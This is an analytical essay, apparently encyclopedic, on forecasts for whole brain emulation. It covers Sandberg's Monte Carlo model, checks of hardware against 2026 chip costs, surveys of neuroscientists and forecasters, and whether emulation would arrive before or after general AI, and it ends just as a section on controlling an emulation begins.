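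The other half of the dilemma concerns consciousness, and no measurement settles it at present. Mandelbaum suggests that wanting something partly consists in feeling a certain way, so an emulation that felt nothing might want nothing and sit idle, like a calculator no one is using. But an emulation, by definition, reproduces the internal causes of the original's behaviour. When a hungry person walks to the kitchen, a chain of events in the brain moves the legs, and an accurate copy would contain the same chain whether or not it felt hungry. The idle emulation is plausible only if feelings affect behaviour through something that the copied physical processes leave out, but Mandelbaum assumes for the sake of argument that every mental event is a physical one.

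## Forecasts of when a human brain could be emulated

Published forecasts for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to the 2200s. Most are one person's judgement or an average of many people's. One comes from an explicit model, so readers can check its assumptions. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) combines guesses about computers, scanning and neuroscience into a probability distribution for the year of arrival.

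### How Sandberg's model works

A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows what the assumptions imply. Sandberg ran his model 100,000 times, and each run has five steps:

1. The program picks the level of detail that an emulation needs. The draw centres on detailed electrophysiology (ion channels and voltages), which the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap favoured, with a spread of about one level. The level determines the computing power required, *C*.
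2. It picks a budget for the computer, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold step in that range is equally likely, so half the budgets are below about $32 million.
3. It picks a future for computer prices. Sandberg took historical data compiled by Koh and Magee, drew a random sample from them with repeats allowed, and fitted an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then levels off. The curve gives *M*(*t*), the computing power that one dollar buys in year *t*. Hardware is ready in the first year when *M*(*t*) × *B* reaches *C*.
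4. It picks a year within three decades of 2014 for serious research on scanning whole brains to begin, and then the time that researchers need to succeed. That time has a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten, and Sandberg flips the sign of any negative draw.
5. It picks how long neuroscientists need to turn scans into a runnable model, counting from the same starting year. Sandberg found this the hardest part to estimate and gave it a standard deviation of 30 years.

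Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three technologies is ready:

*T* = max(*T*ₕ, *T*ₛ, *T*ₙ),

where the subscripts stand for hardware, scanning and neuroscience. In one run, for example, scanning research might begin in 2030 and succeed in 2042, a big enough computer might become affordable in 2050, and neuroscientists might finish in 2061. The program would record an arrival in 2061, with neuroscience as the last bottleneck.

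### What the model predicts

If emulation ever arrives, it has a 50% chance of arriving before 2064, according to the model. Of the runs in which it arrives, a quarter have it before 2053, three quarters before 2080, and only 2.4% before 2040.

Sandberg's dates leave out the 20% of runs in which computers level off before they are powerful enough for emulation. With those runs included, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s. These figures are still too high as overall probabilities, because the model assumes that brains are computable and that a scan can capture the relevant data. Sandberg says that nobody can estimate the probability that those assumptions are false. He also warns against treating the 20% as a serious estimate of the odds of failure.

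Hardware is the last technology to arrive in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg cares about this split because it affects how much warning people would get. When hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone can see that only computing power is missing. When neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may come after a long period in which outsiders saw no progress and stopped paying attention.

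These results depend heavily on the hardware data. Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older data set compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and again with exponential curves, which never level off.

| | Koh and Magee data, S-curve | Nordhaus data, S-curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which hardware never suffices | 20% | 51% | None |
| Median arrival, if it arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
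| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | Nearly always |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | Rarely |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Rarely |

The median in the Nordhaus column covers only the runs in which emulation succeeds, which are fewer than half. These are disproportionately runs in which the brain turned out to be easy to emulate, so emulation arrives early. A median calculated this way can move earlier even as success becomes less likely, which is why the column looks more optimistic than the first. With the failed runs included, the chance of emulation by 2059 is only about 25%, and it never reaches 50%.

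The exponential curves give a much later date because they follow the long-term trend in computer prices and largely do not capture the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg writes that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". That is fair for his broad conclusion that the probability can go from negligible to substantial within a few decades, but it is hard to accept for the date, which moves by half a century when he changes the shape of one curve without changing his beliefs about brains.

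The most optimistic S-curves also exceed physical limits. At the upper end of the model's 90% range for 2100, one dollar buys 3 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter, so a dollar would have to buy about 300 kilograms of matter computing at that limit. This is a reason to distrust the model's extremes, but it has little effect on the median, because scanning or neuroscience is the last to be ready in such runs anyway.

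Correcting another weakness would push every date later. *Will We Hit a Wall?* (Alstott, 2014) argues that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on, and that the neglected ones may include slow-moving bottlenecks. If three technologies each have an even chance of being ready by a given year, and the chances are independent, the probability that all three are ready is one in eight. With six, it is one in 64. Sandberg's model has three technologies, and the effect is smaller there because two of them share a starting date. The model has no separate entry for preserving the brain, tracing the neurons or building a virtual body.

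Sandberg asks readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. The model is useful because anyone who disagrees with a guess can replace it and see how the predictions change.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI forecasting from the research organisation RAND, wrongly attributes the 2064 figure to the 2008 roadmap. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thought human emulation would be possible before mid-century if technology trends continued and enough money was available. The median of 2064 comes from version 1.2 of Sandberg's 2014 paper. Earlier versions used the Nordhaus data, which give a median of 2059.

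### Testing the model against 2026

The hardware step is the easiest to check. At roughly the level of detail that Sandberg thought most likely, one human emulation running in real time needs about 2.7 petabytes of fast memory. It also needs between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, depending on whether the program skips synapses that are receiving no signals. Sandberg's budget range goes up to a billion dollars. Large buyers pay different prices for an H100, so the table uses three assumed prices, which cover only the chips.

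| Assumed price per H100 | Chips for $1 billion | Arithmetic, FLOP/s | Fast memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 50,000 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.0 petabytes |
| $30,000 | 33,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 petabytes |
| $40,000 | 25,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 petabytes |

At $30,000 a chip, a billion dollars would buy almost exactly enough memory for one emulation. The same chips would provide several times the computing speed needed if the program skips silent synapses, but only about a sixth of it if the program doesn't. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes of memory would fit the same budget if they cost no more than about $106,000 each. Networking, buildings and electricity would cost extra, but a large project could now afford a computer of this kind.

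Sandberg left memory out of the model because he thought storage would very likely be sufficient many years before processing power was. However, an efficient program runs out of memory before processing power. He also noted that a project could start earlier if it ran its emulation slowly, because a tenth of the speed needs a tenth of the processing power. A slow emulation would still have to store every synapse, though it could use cheaper and slower memory.

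Electricity is not an obstacle at this level of detail either. At 700 watts each, the 34,000 H100s needed for one emulation would draw about 24 megawatts, roughly a million times the power of a human brain but an ordinary load for a large data centre. In some of Sandberg's scenarios, a single emulation needed more power than the world generated.

None of this makes the hardware affordable in most of the model's runs. The middle budget of $32 million buys about 1,050 chips, a thirtieth of what one emulation needs, so prices would have to halve five more times. But these budgets make little sense compared with the cost of the rest of the project. The microscopes alone would cost billions of dollars on the most favourable assumptions, so anyone who could pay for the scan could also pay for the computer.

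If emulation required much finer detail, hardware would again be the obstacle. Sandberg found that emulation is unlikely ever to be feasible if it takes more than 10²⁷ million instructions per second, which is roughly the requirement for simulating a brain's proteins. Counting one floating-point operation as one instruction, a billion dollars' worth of H100s falls short of that by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁴, or 49 doublings. Computing power per dollar would have to double about every 15 months from today's level to reach the model's median projection for 2100.

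Scanning now looks harder than the model assumes. Sandberg compared scanning a human brain to mapping the human genome, and assumed it would take about a decade once work started in earnest. His distribution gives a 2% chance that it takes more than 30 years. Progress on mice suggests a slower pace. Schons reports that a programme the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain.

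The starting date has slipped too. In 40% of the model's runs, the shift to industrial, brain-scale scanning happens by 2026. That shift has not happened for human brains, so those runs are wrong. Dropping them moves the average starting date from 2029 to 2035, and the average date of a successful scan from about 2041 to 2047. It also makes the model's forecast for neuroscience six years later.

Neuroscience is the hardest step to test. Sandberg doubts that anyone can estimate how long it will take to interpret the scans, because people will learn what kind of problem it is only after solving much of it. One crude measure of progress is the rate at which instruments can record living neurons. According to Schons, electrodes in the 1980s sampled about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 data points a second. The best recordings in mice now cover a million neurons at about two images a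 second, or two million data points a second. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17 trillion data points a second.

The recording rate has therefore doubled about every three and a half years, and it needs 23 more doublings. At that pace, researchers would reach the human figure around 2110. Schons gives the current speed as 20 images a second, which would bring the date forward to about 2080. Neither year is a serious forecast, because the trend may stop and researchers may not need a complete recording if they can learn to predict activity from structure. But anyone who expects a human emulation much before 2080 is implicitly assuming that such predictions will work.

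If an emulation only needs to go as deep as synapses and ion channels, computing power is no longer likely to be the last bottleneck. The scan is limited mostly by money. The functional model is a worse problem, because the recordings it needs can't currently be made on any budget. In the main version of Sandberg's forecast, neuroscience finishes last in 35% of runs, which now looks much too low. Those runs also have the least warning, and in many of them there is already more than enough computing power.

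### What other forecasters expect

Eth, Foust and Whale asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063 in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014). They wrote the paper in 2013, shortly before Sandberg's. Their list of necessary technologies is similar to his: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. They add simulating a body and its surroundings, which Sandberg mentions but does not model.

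They described four scenarios instead of calculating a probability for each year. The scenarios are based on two factors they considered both important and hard to predict. One was whether engineers could develop tiny probes that gather data throughout a living brain. The other was whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They thought the most likely scenario was one in which emulation arrives and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

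Their emphasis on probes has held up well, because such probes would supply recordings from deep inside the brain, which today's microscopes cannot get. But Daniel Eth, one of the authors, writes in an undated comment on a prediction market that he has become a lot more pessimistic about emulation arriving before other forms of general AI. One reason is that the brain evolved rather than being designed, so its neurons probably affect one another through many side channels, all of which modellers would have to find and check.

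Schons's 2026 estimate is the most detailed recent one. He expects an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years. He expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at a cost of about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. The Allen Institute also describes human emulation as probably a few decades away, but its statement adds little independent support because its researcher Anton Arkhipov co-authored the survey that Schons led.

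Schons's late 2040s date for emulating a human brain is the early end of his range. He calls his dates "optimistic", makes them conditional on success with a small brain first, and says the human date could easily slip by another 20 to 50 years, which extends his range to the late 2090s. He does not give a median. Sandberg's 2064 and the 2070s both fall well within this range.

Neuroscientists as a group expect a much longer wait. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), published in the journal *PLOS ONE*, reports a survey of 312 of them, sent out between August and October 2024. Of the respondents, 33 were researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory, and 279 were people listed in the abstracts of a large computational neuroscience conference. They made up 12% and 7% of those the invitation reached in each group. About three quarters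 of the respondents in each group finished the questionnaire.

The researchers asked for the year by which "there will have existed a whole brain emulation" of at least one worm, mouse and human. For each species, participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that this would have happened. The median answers were as follows:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
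|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Participants chose from a fixed list of years. The options after 2095 were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". An answer of 2125 could therefore stand for any year from about 2110 to 2137, which makes the human figures less precise than they look.

The response rates were 7% and 12%, so the results could be biased, as people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues reduced this risk by describing the survey in the invitation only as one about the neuroscience of memory, and by paying $20 or $75 for a completed questionnaire. Two of the three authors work for organisations that preserve brains or bodies, and a cryonics research fund paid for the study. These interests would more naturally favour early dates, so they do not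 explain why the median forecast for human brain emulation was a century away.

The long gap between mouse and human is the most puzzling feature of the answers. The median participant allowed 20 years to get from the worm to the mouse, which has more than 200,000 times as many neurons, but 60 years to get from the mouse to the human, which has only about 1,200 times as many. Schons allows between one and two decades to get from mouse to human. Participants may have been thinking of experiments that researchers can do on mice but not on people, such as altering neurons genetically or implanting large numbers of probes. They may also have doubted that anyone would fund the work.

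Other answers in the survey support the view that functional data are a major obstacle. Participants estimated the probability that an emulation of an ideally preserved brain could in theory reproduce the original's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40% if recordings were available only from other members of the species, and 62% if there were also recordings from the same animal before it died.

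Schons and the survey participants disagree about when small animals will be emulated, and people will be able to check this fairly soon. If his fly or zebrafish model arrives by about 2034, it will come a decade before the median participant expected even a worm emulation. That would be good but not conclusive evidence that neuroscientists underestimated the field, since a crawling worm is unusually hard to record. If there is no convincing model of any small animal by the end of 2035, Schons's dates for mice and humans will also fail, because he made them conditional on that first success.

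Forecasting platforms give dates between these two. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) showed an estimate of November 2073 from 173 forecasters. A related question, Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), showed a range of January 2042 to 2207 around the same estimate. That range includes nearly every other date forecast in this field. The forecasters also have no experience with similar questions, because nobody has yet completed an emulation of any animal.

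At the sceptical end, a neuroscientist quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* expects mind uploading to work one day but would be "shocked" to see it within 100 years. He thinks 200 years is possible.

### Why the dates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what has to exist on the date in question.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | Main condition |
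|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | One human emulation running in real time | Median 2064 | Emulation arrives eventually |
| Eth and colleagues, 2014 | A human mind with its memories and skills intact | Likely by 2063 | None stated |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, surveyed 2024 | An emulation whose behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's | Median 2125 | None; "Never" was an option |
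| Metaculus, 2025 | A human brain emulated in full | November 2073 | None stated |
| Schons, 2026 | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later | Success with a small brain, and ample funding |

Schons forecasts a generic emulation, which is an easier target than the one the neuroscientists were asked about. He calls transferring a whole identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder" and gives no date for it. The survey's definition requires a copy that responds just as the original brain would, so a copy of a person would need that person's memories. This difference probably explains some of the gap of about 75 years between his date and the survey's median, but nobody has asked the same people about both kinds of emulation, so the size of the effect is unknown. Sarma and colleagues point out that in surveys about AI, different framings of the same definition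 have shifted estimates by 10 to 15 years.

A stricter definition of emulation does not always come with a lower forecast. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the question *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed before January 1st, 2040?* stood at 10% in December 2025. To count, the technology must scan at least 90% of a brain's neurons, synapses and glial cells and preserve the person's memory and personality. This target is stricter than Sandberg's, yet the probability is about four times the 2.4% he gave for the same deadline. Few people had traded on the question, so the higher figure probably means very little.

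Conditions can affect a forecast even more than definitions. A second Manifold question, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, written by Harlan Stewart, stood at 38%. That figure applies only if no other human-level AI has arrived first, so it is not a forecast that emulation will probably arrive in the 2050s. In the comments, Eth put about 1% on emulation arriving by 2053 and before other general AI, and guessed that there was a 40% chance of no general AI by then. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.5%, which is lower than the market's 38% by a factor of about 15, even though both answer the same conditional question. His unconditional figure was lower still.

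Forecasters also make different assumptions about funding. Schons describes what a well-funded programme could achieve, beginning with about $100 million to turn small-animal research into an industrial process. Only a few hundred researchers worldwide now work on brain emulation, mostly in separate academic laboratories. The combined recording and scan of one larval zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The survey asked when an emulation will have existed, so its participants had to guess whether anyone would fund one. Sandberg's model includes a budget for the computer but not for the scan, and it represents all other funding decisions by the date when research starts. If governments and companies keep funding the work as they do now, the late 2040s is too early for a human emulation, even if Schons is right about the technology.

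The largest open disagreement is over how much AI will speed up the work. Sandberg's model does not include any speedup from AI. Schons expects AI to speed up some parts extraordinarily but doubts that the whole project will speed up as much. The project has dozens of steps, and many can't start until earlier ones finish. The slowest steps involve physical tissue, and their speed is limited by chemistry. For example, if a 40-year programme were half laboratory work and half analysis, and AI made the analysis instantaneous, the laboratory work would still take 20 years.

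The record so far fits this argument. AI has greatly sped up the proofreading of neuron tracings, which is a digital task, but it has not made nerve cells mature faster. The argument is weaker for AI that can do all the work of scientists and engineers. Such systems could design better microscopes, run thousands of experiments in parallel and find ways to need less data. The 20 years of laboratory work in the example would then also shrink, although nobody knows by how much.

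Metaculus forecasters appear to agree with Schons. In November 2025, 76 forecasters put the chance at 1% on *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024). The same page listed a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available within five years of general AI, so the platform's users do not think biology in general is too slow for AI to transform. They seem to regard uploading as a special case. They may think that even very capable AI would need longer than five years, or that few people would want to be uploaded once other treatments could keep them alive.

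## Whether emulation would come before or after general AI

Emulation is one possible route to human-level machine intelligence, and people once took seriously the idea that it would arrive before general AI. *Replication Ethics* (2017) describes it as a serious contender. Most people who compare the forecasts today expect general AI to arrive first, by years or decades. Whether they are right depends more on whether AI development stalls than on progress in brain research.

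### Why emulation once looked quicker

According to the older argument, emulation would come before general AI if engineers were slow to discover how to design a mind. Designing one requires principles that nobody knows yet, but brains already work, so people could copy one without discovering those principles. Copying would depend on microscopes and computers, which tend to improve steadily, so the arrival of emulation looked easier to predict than the discovery.

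Ray Kurzweil made a well-known version of this case in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he estimated that a brain handles about 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second and that each takes about 1,000 calculations to model, or 10¹⁹ a second in total. That is close to today's estimate of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for a fairly detailed emulation. But Kurzweil thought 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to match what each brain region does, and he expected human-level AI by the 2020s or 2030s.

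His lower figure partly undermines the argument because it assumes simplified models of brain regions, and building those models requires the understanding that copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

Others doubt that even a detailed copy could work without such understanding. Reverse-engineering the brain would mean working out, for instance, why certain neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for the hormone oxytocin. The optimistic view is that a copier can record the receptors without knowing why they are there. The essay *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* tentatively associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson and a researcher known as Davidad. If the essay's pessimism is justified, emulation needs both the scan and much of the theory.

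Machine learning has since weakened the older argument more than any of its critics have. Engineers now train large networks without a theory of how the trained network thinks, so emulation is no longer the only route that doesn't require one. Emulation also receives far less funding. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, puts spending on AI at hundreds of billions of dollars and spending on emulation at probably the low tens of millions a year, a ratio of roughly ten thousand to one.

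Brain research also moves more slowly than AI research. MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate that mapping a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. General AI would arrive within that time according to several forecasts, and a mouse map would still be a long way from a human emulation.

### What experts on digital minds expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to consider only systems that could be benefited or harmed at least about as much as a typical human.

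Participants gave the probability that each kind of system could in principle have experiences. They also divided 100% between the possible kinds of first digital mind and the possibility that there will never be one.

| Kind of system | Could have experiences, median | Will be the first digital mind, median | Will be the first digital mind, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% | 18.0% |
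| Machine learning | 70% | 50% | 47.1% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 85% | 10% | 12.2% |
| No digital mind, ever | Not asked | 20% | 24.5% |

The participants considered brain simulations the systems most likely to be conscious but did not expect them soon. Some pointed to the record of large projects, including a branch of Europe's Human Brain Project (2013–2023) that they thought had failed to meet its ambitious goals. They expected funding to keep going to AI that companies can sell. One view was that an emulation would be the first digital mind only if progress in machine learning stalled.

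Caviola and Saad asked for the probability that the first digital mind of any kind would come before general AI, which they defined as a system that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median of 64 answers was 27.5% and the mean was 30.7%. They didn't ask the same question about emulation, but a conscious human emulation would be a digital mind, so the mean answer implies a probability of at most about 31% that one would come before general AI.

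The participants' expectation must be well below the 31% ceiling, because that figure also covers conscious machine-learning systems. The mean answers imply about a 23% chance that the first digital mind, if one ever exists, will be a brain simulation. Applying that share to the 31% gives about 7%. This is probably still too high, because participants expected brain simulations to take longer than other kinds of digital minds, and the brain simulation category also includes simulated animals.

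These numbers deserve limited weight because, as Caviola and Saad warn, their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. Still, one relevant reason participants gave was that emulation could come first only if the world coordinated a moratorium on building general AI through machine learning.

### Dates for general AI

Sarma and colleagues collected forecasts of general AI as they stood in early 2026. They define general AI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but the forecasters they cite use several other definitions. The table also includes the view of the memo's author.

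| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of AI laboratories and other forecasters | General AI, definitions vary | One to four years from early 2026 |
| Metaculus | Systems that pass the tests in its questions, some involving robots | About five years from 2025 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | General AI, definitions vary | Central estimates in the 2030s |
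| The 2026 memo | General AI, not defined further | Probably within 5 to 10 years, and within 20 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey but differ by 69 years. Full automation requires engineers to build the machines and businesses to use them. The order of arrival depends on when a system first exists, so 2047 is the better choice for a slow forecast.

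The survey's forecast is also old. Its participants answered in 2023, and the same question had produced a median of 2060 a year earlier. Sarma and colleagues find that estimates from several methods have moved earlier, although they consider all the methods immature. Laboratory leaders have commercial reasons to predict fast progress. A central date in the 2030s, between the survey's forecast and the laboratory leaders' predictions, is a reasonable fast forecast to use in a calculation.

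### How likely emulation is to come first

Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that someone has emulated a human brain by year *t*, and *p*(*t*) the probability that general AI first arrives in that year. If the two dates are independent, then

*P*(emulation first) = Σ *p*(*t*) × *F*(*t*).

*F* comes from Sandberg's model. If emulation ever arrives, the model gives a 2.4% chance that it arrives before 2040, 25% before 2053, 50% before 2064 and 75% before 2080. The example below assumes that the chance is zero until 2030 and then rises in a straight line from each date to the next.

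The table gives central dates for general AI without a spread, so the example assumes one. In each forecast, the early date has a probability of 25%, the middle date 50%, and the late date 25%. The dates are 2030, 2035 and 2045 in the fast forecast, and 2035, 2047 and 2075 in the slow one.

| Year general AI arrives | Chance an emulation already exists | Probability in fast forecast | Probability in slow forecast |
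|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | About 0% | 25% | None |
| 2035 | 1.2% | 50% | 25% |
| 2045 | 11% | 25% | None |
| 2047 | 15% | None | 50% |
| 2075 | 67% | None | 25% |
| **Emulation first, if it ever arrives** | | **3.4%** | **24%** |
| **Emulation first, counting failures** | | **2.7%** | **20%** |

The bottom row accounts for the 20% of Sandberg's runs in which computers never become powerful enough. The chance of emulation coming first is about seven times as high under the slow forecast as under the fast one, but general AI is still more likely to come first in both.

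In the slow forecast, emulation has a 24% chance of coming first, and 17 of those percentage points come from the 25% chance that general AI is delayed until 2075. So even in this forecast, when emulation comes first, it is usually because AI is delayed for half a century, and seldom because brain research is unusually quick. If general AI did not arrive until 2116, emulation would have at least a 60% chance of coming first.

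Changing the emulation forecast has less effect than changing the AI forecast, at least among versions of Sandberg's model. With his older hardware data, the bottom row becomes 4% and 16%. Shifting his distribution six years later, because industrial-scale scanning of human brains has not begun, gives 0.4% and 13%. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 would put the figures lower. Their median estimate was a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. Every date for general AI in the example is 2075 or earlier, so the chance of emulation coming first cannot exceed 10% on either forecast.

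### Why the two dates are linked

The calculation treats the dates as if they came from separate lotteries, but the same events would move both of them.

The most obvious link is computing power, which general AI and emulation both need in large amounts. Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's runs. If chips stop getting cheaper, general AI may well be late, but many of those emulations will be late too. The row for 2075 does not account for this, because it is based on AI being delayed for decades while emulation stays on schedule. If whatever delayed AI also halved the chance of an emulation by 2075, the slow result would fall from 20% to about 13%.

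This link is probably weaker than Sandberg's model implies, because a lack of data now limits brain models more than hardware does. A chip shortage could slow AI while microscopes and electrodes kept improving. A war or a long recession that cut research budgets would still affect both fields.

AI also speeds up neuroscience. It has already sped up proofreading, and better AI would help researchers design experiments and fit models. Before general AI exists, this help brings emulation forward somewhat. But the same progress also brings general AI closer, so if emulation comes early, general AI probably will too. Once general AI exists, further help makes emulation arrive sooner but can't change which came first.

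Brain research can also influence AI development. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers will be able to emulate parts of the brain well before they can emulate a whole one, and that AI engineers could use what they learned from these partial emulations. Unusually fast progress towards emulation might therefore produce brain-inspired general AI before anyone emulated a whole brain. According to the memo, this effect is very small at present levels of funding, but it would grow if brain research became the leading route to human-level AI.

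All of these links reduce the chance that emulation comes first, because when two dates tend to move together, the one expected later is less likely to come first. For anyone who accepts Sandberg's dates, the 2.7% and 20% are therefore better read as upper figures than as central ones. The main exception is a deliberate halt to AI development, which would delay general AI while brain research could continue.

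### How long after general AI

If general AI comes first, it could help build an emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long that would take if AI removed every obstacle except the physical ones.

| Step | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Functional model | 3–12 months | Researchers grow neurons, stimulate them, and work out how they change with experience |
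| Mouse validation | 2–4 months | They scan a mouse, emulate it, and compare its behaviour with a living animal's |
| Human scan | 2–4 months | They prepare, image and reconstruct a human brain |
| **Total** | **7–20 months** | |

The functional model may take longest because each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature. The optimistic version needs two batches, one to derive the rules and another to check them. It also assumes AI can work out most of the rules by simulating synapses molecule by molecule. A simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical one, although better algorithms could narrow the gap. If the simulations weren't good enough, researchers would need three or four batches, which would take six to twelve months.

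The later steps have to wait for the earlier ones. Testing an emulated mouse is pointless until there is a reasonable functional model to run it on. The mouse emulation must then work before anyone commits to a human scan, because a brain can be scanned only once. According to the memo, at least one or two rounds of corrections on mice are likely, and a careful project might also test monkeys.

The memo's minimum for the whole sequence is about six months, slightly less than the sum of the shortest steps, presumably because a little of the work can overlap. That minimum requires simulations that largely work, success at the first attempt, and about $10 billion of equipment. More than twelve months is more likely, according to the memo. Its opening summary is even more cautious, stating that emulation could come several years after general AI, but probably not several months after.

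The six-month figure depends on a great deal of preparation. Finishing a human scan in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes, costing $11–16 billion, on the favourable estimate that a scan requires 16,000 microscope-years. No such microscope exists yet, so engineers would have to design it and build all 64,000 while biologists were still growing neurons.

In the memo, superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, removes the obstacles that are not physical. Forecasters usually define general AI by a lower standard, as AI that can do what human experts do. The wait between the first general AI and emulation would therefore also include any time it takes to reach superintelligence, and the time before somebody decides that emulating a brain is the best use of the AI, the money and the factories.

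Schons doubts that gains from AI would multiply across a chain of physical steps, which is a reason to expect further delay. Some of the necessary skills take years or decades of hands-on training, specialised equipment is expensive, and ethical rules restrict work on human brain tissue. Researchers needed hundreds of attempts to get a combined recording and scan of one larval zebrafish.

Success at the first attempt is a demanding assumption, even when each step is likely to work. If a project has 24 steps and each has a 95% chance of working the first time, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. With 36 steps, it is about 16%.

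The memo quotes Schons's doubts and largely agrees with them for the period before general AI, but differs from Schons on how much would change afterwards. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, a little over 20 years from now. Finishing that work in one year would mean speeding up the whole programme twentyfold, including the parts that AI helps least. The memo also aims at a harder target than Schons's generic emulation, because it wants to emulate a particular person who can keep learning.

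A defender of the memo could reply that AI, unlike human laboratories, could run hundreds of variants of an experiment at once, so a failed attempt would cost money but little time. That works for chemistry and staining, but less well for finding out whether an emulation stays sane and recognisable over a long period. The memo estimates that a human emulation could run at most about five times as fast as a living brain, so checking one year of its mental life would take at least ten weeks, and each correction would need another run.

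The memo's six months is best treated as the shortest delay that biology and chemistry would allow, not as a forecast. A delay of several years looks more likely, and Metaculus forecasters are more pessimistic, giving uploading a 1% chance of arriving within five years of general AI. But if AI compressed decades of laboratory work into a year or two, emulation could arrive in the 2030s, though still after general AI.

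### What could reverse the order

The clearest way for emulation to come first is a long halt to AI development. If governments stopped work on more capable AI in 2030, the halt would have to last nearly 20 years if Schons's optimistic date is right, or 34 years if Sandberg's median of 2064 is. Even then, emulation would not be certain. Manifold's traders gave it only a 38% chance by 2053, assuming no general AI arrives first.

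An emulation would need tens of thousands of AI chips, so if governments enforced a halt to AI development by limiting chip production or large data centres, they might block emulation too, unless they made an exception for it. Research tools such as automatic neuron tracing would also improve more slowly if the halt covered the AI they rely on.

A halt could come later, after general AI exists but before superintelligence. Researchers could then use existing AI to work on emulation, which might shorten the necessary pause from decades to a few years. General AI would still have come first, but the halt could allow emulated people to exist before AI goes far beyond human ability. The memo considers this situation the most favourable to emulation.

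Money might also change the order. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* accepts that hundreds of billions of dollars in research funding, as AI now receives, would bring emulation meaningfully closer. That much could in principle cover even the high end of Schons's cost estimate. But the memo describes funding on that scale as unlikely before general AI arrives. AI already gives investors products to sell, whereas an emulation project might spend decades on flies and mice before it could emulate a human brain.

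Even with the money, the field's few hundred researchers would need time to train recruits and build laboratories before they could spend billions sensibly. For this reason, according to the memo, a billion-dollar investment would have basically no useful effect if general AI is less than five years away. The money would also be hard to direct well. The greatest need is to understand the rules by which neurons change with experience, and almost nobody works on those now. A programme that bought microscopes first could complete a wiring map without recording the molecules the functional model required.

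## What it means to control an emulation and to lose control of it

A human emulation would run on computers that somebody owned, and the owner could switch it off like any other program. But the emulation might also be a person, with its own plans and with friends outside. "Control" of an emulation covers several powers, and different people can hold them.

### Who can control what

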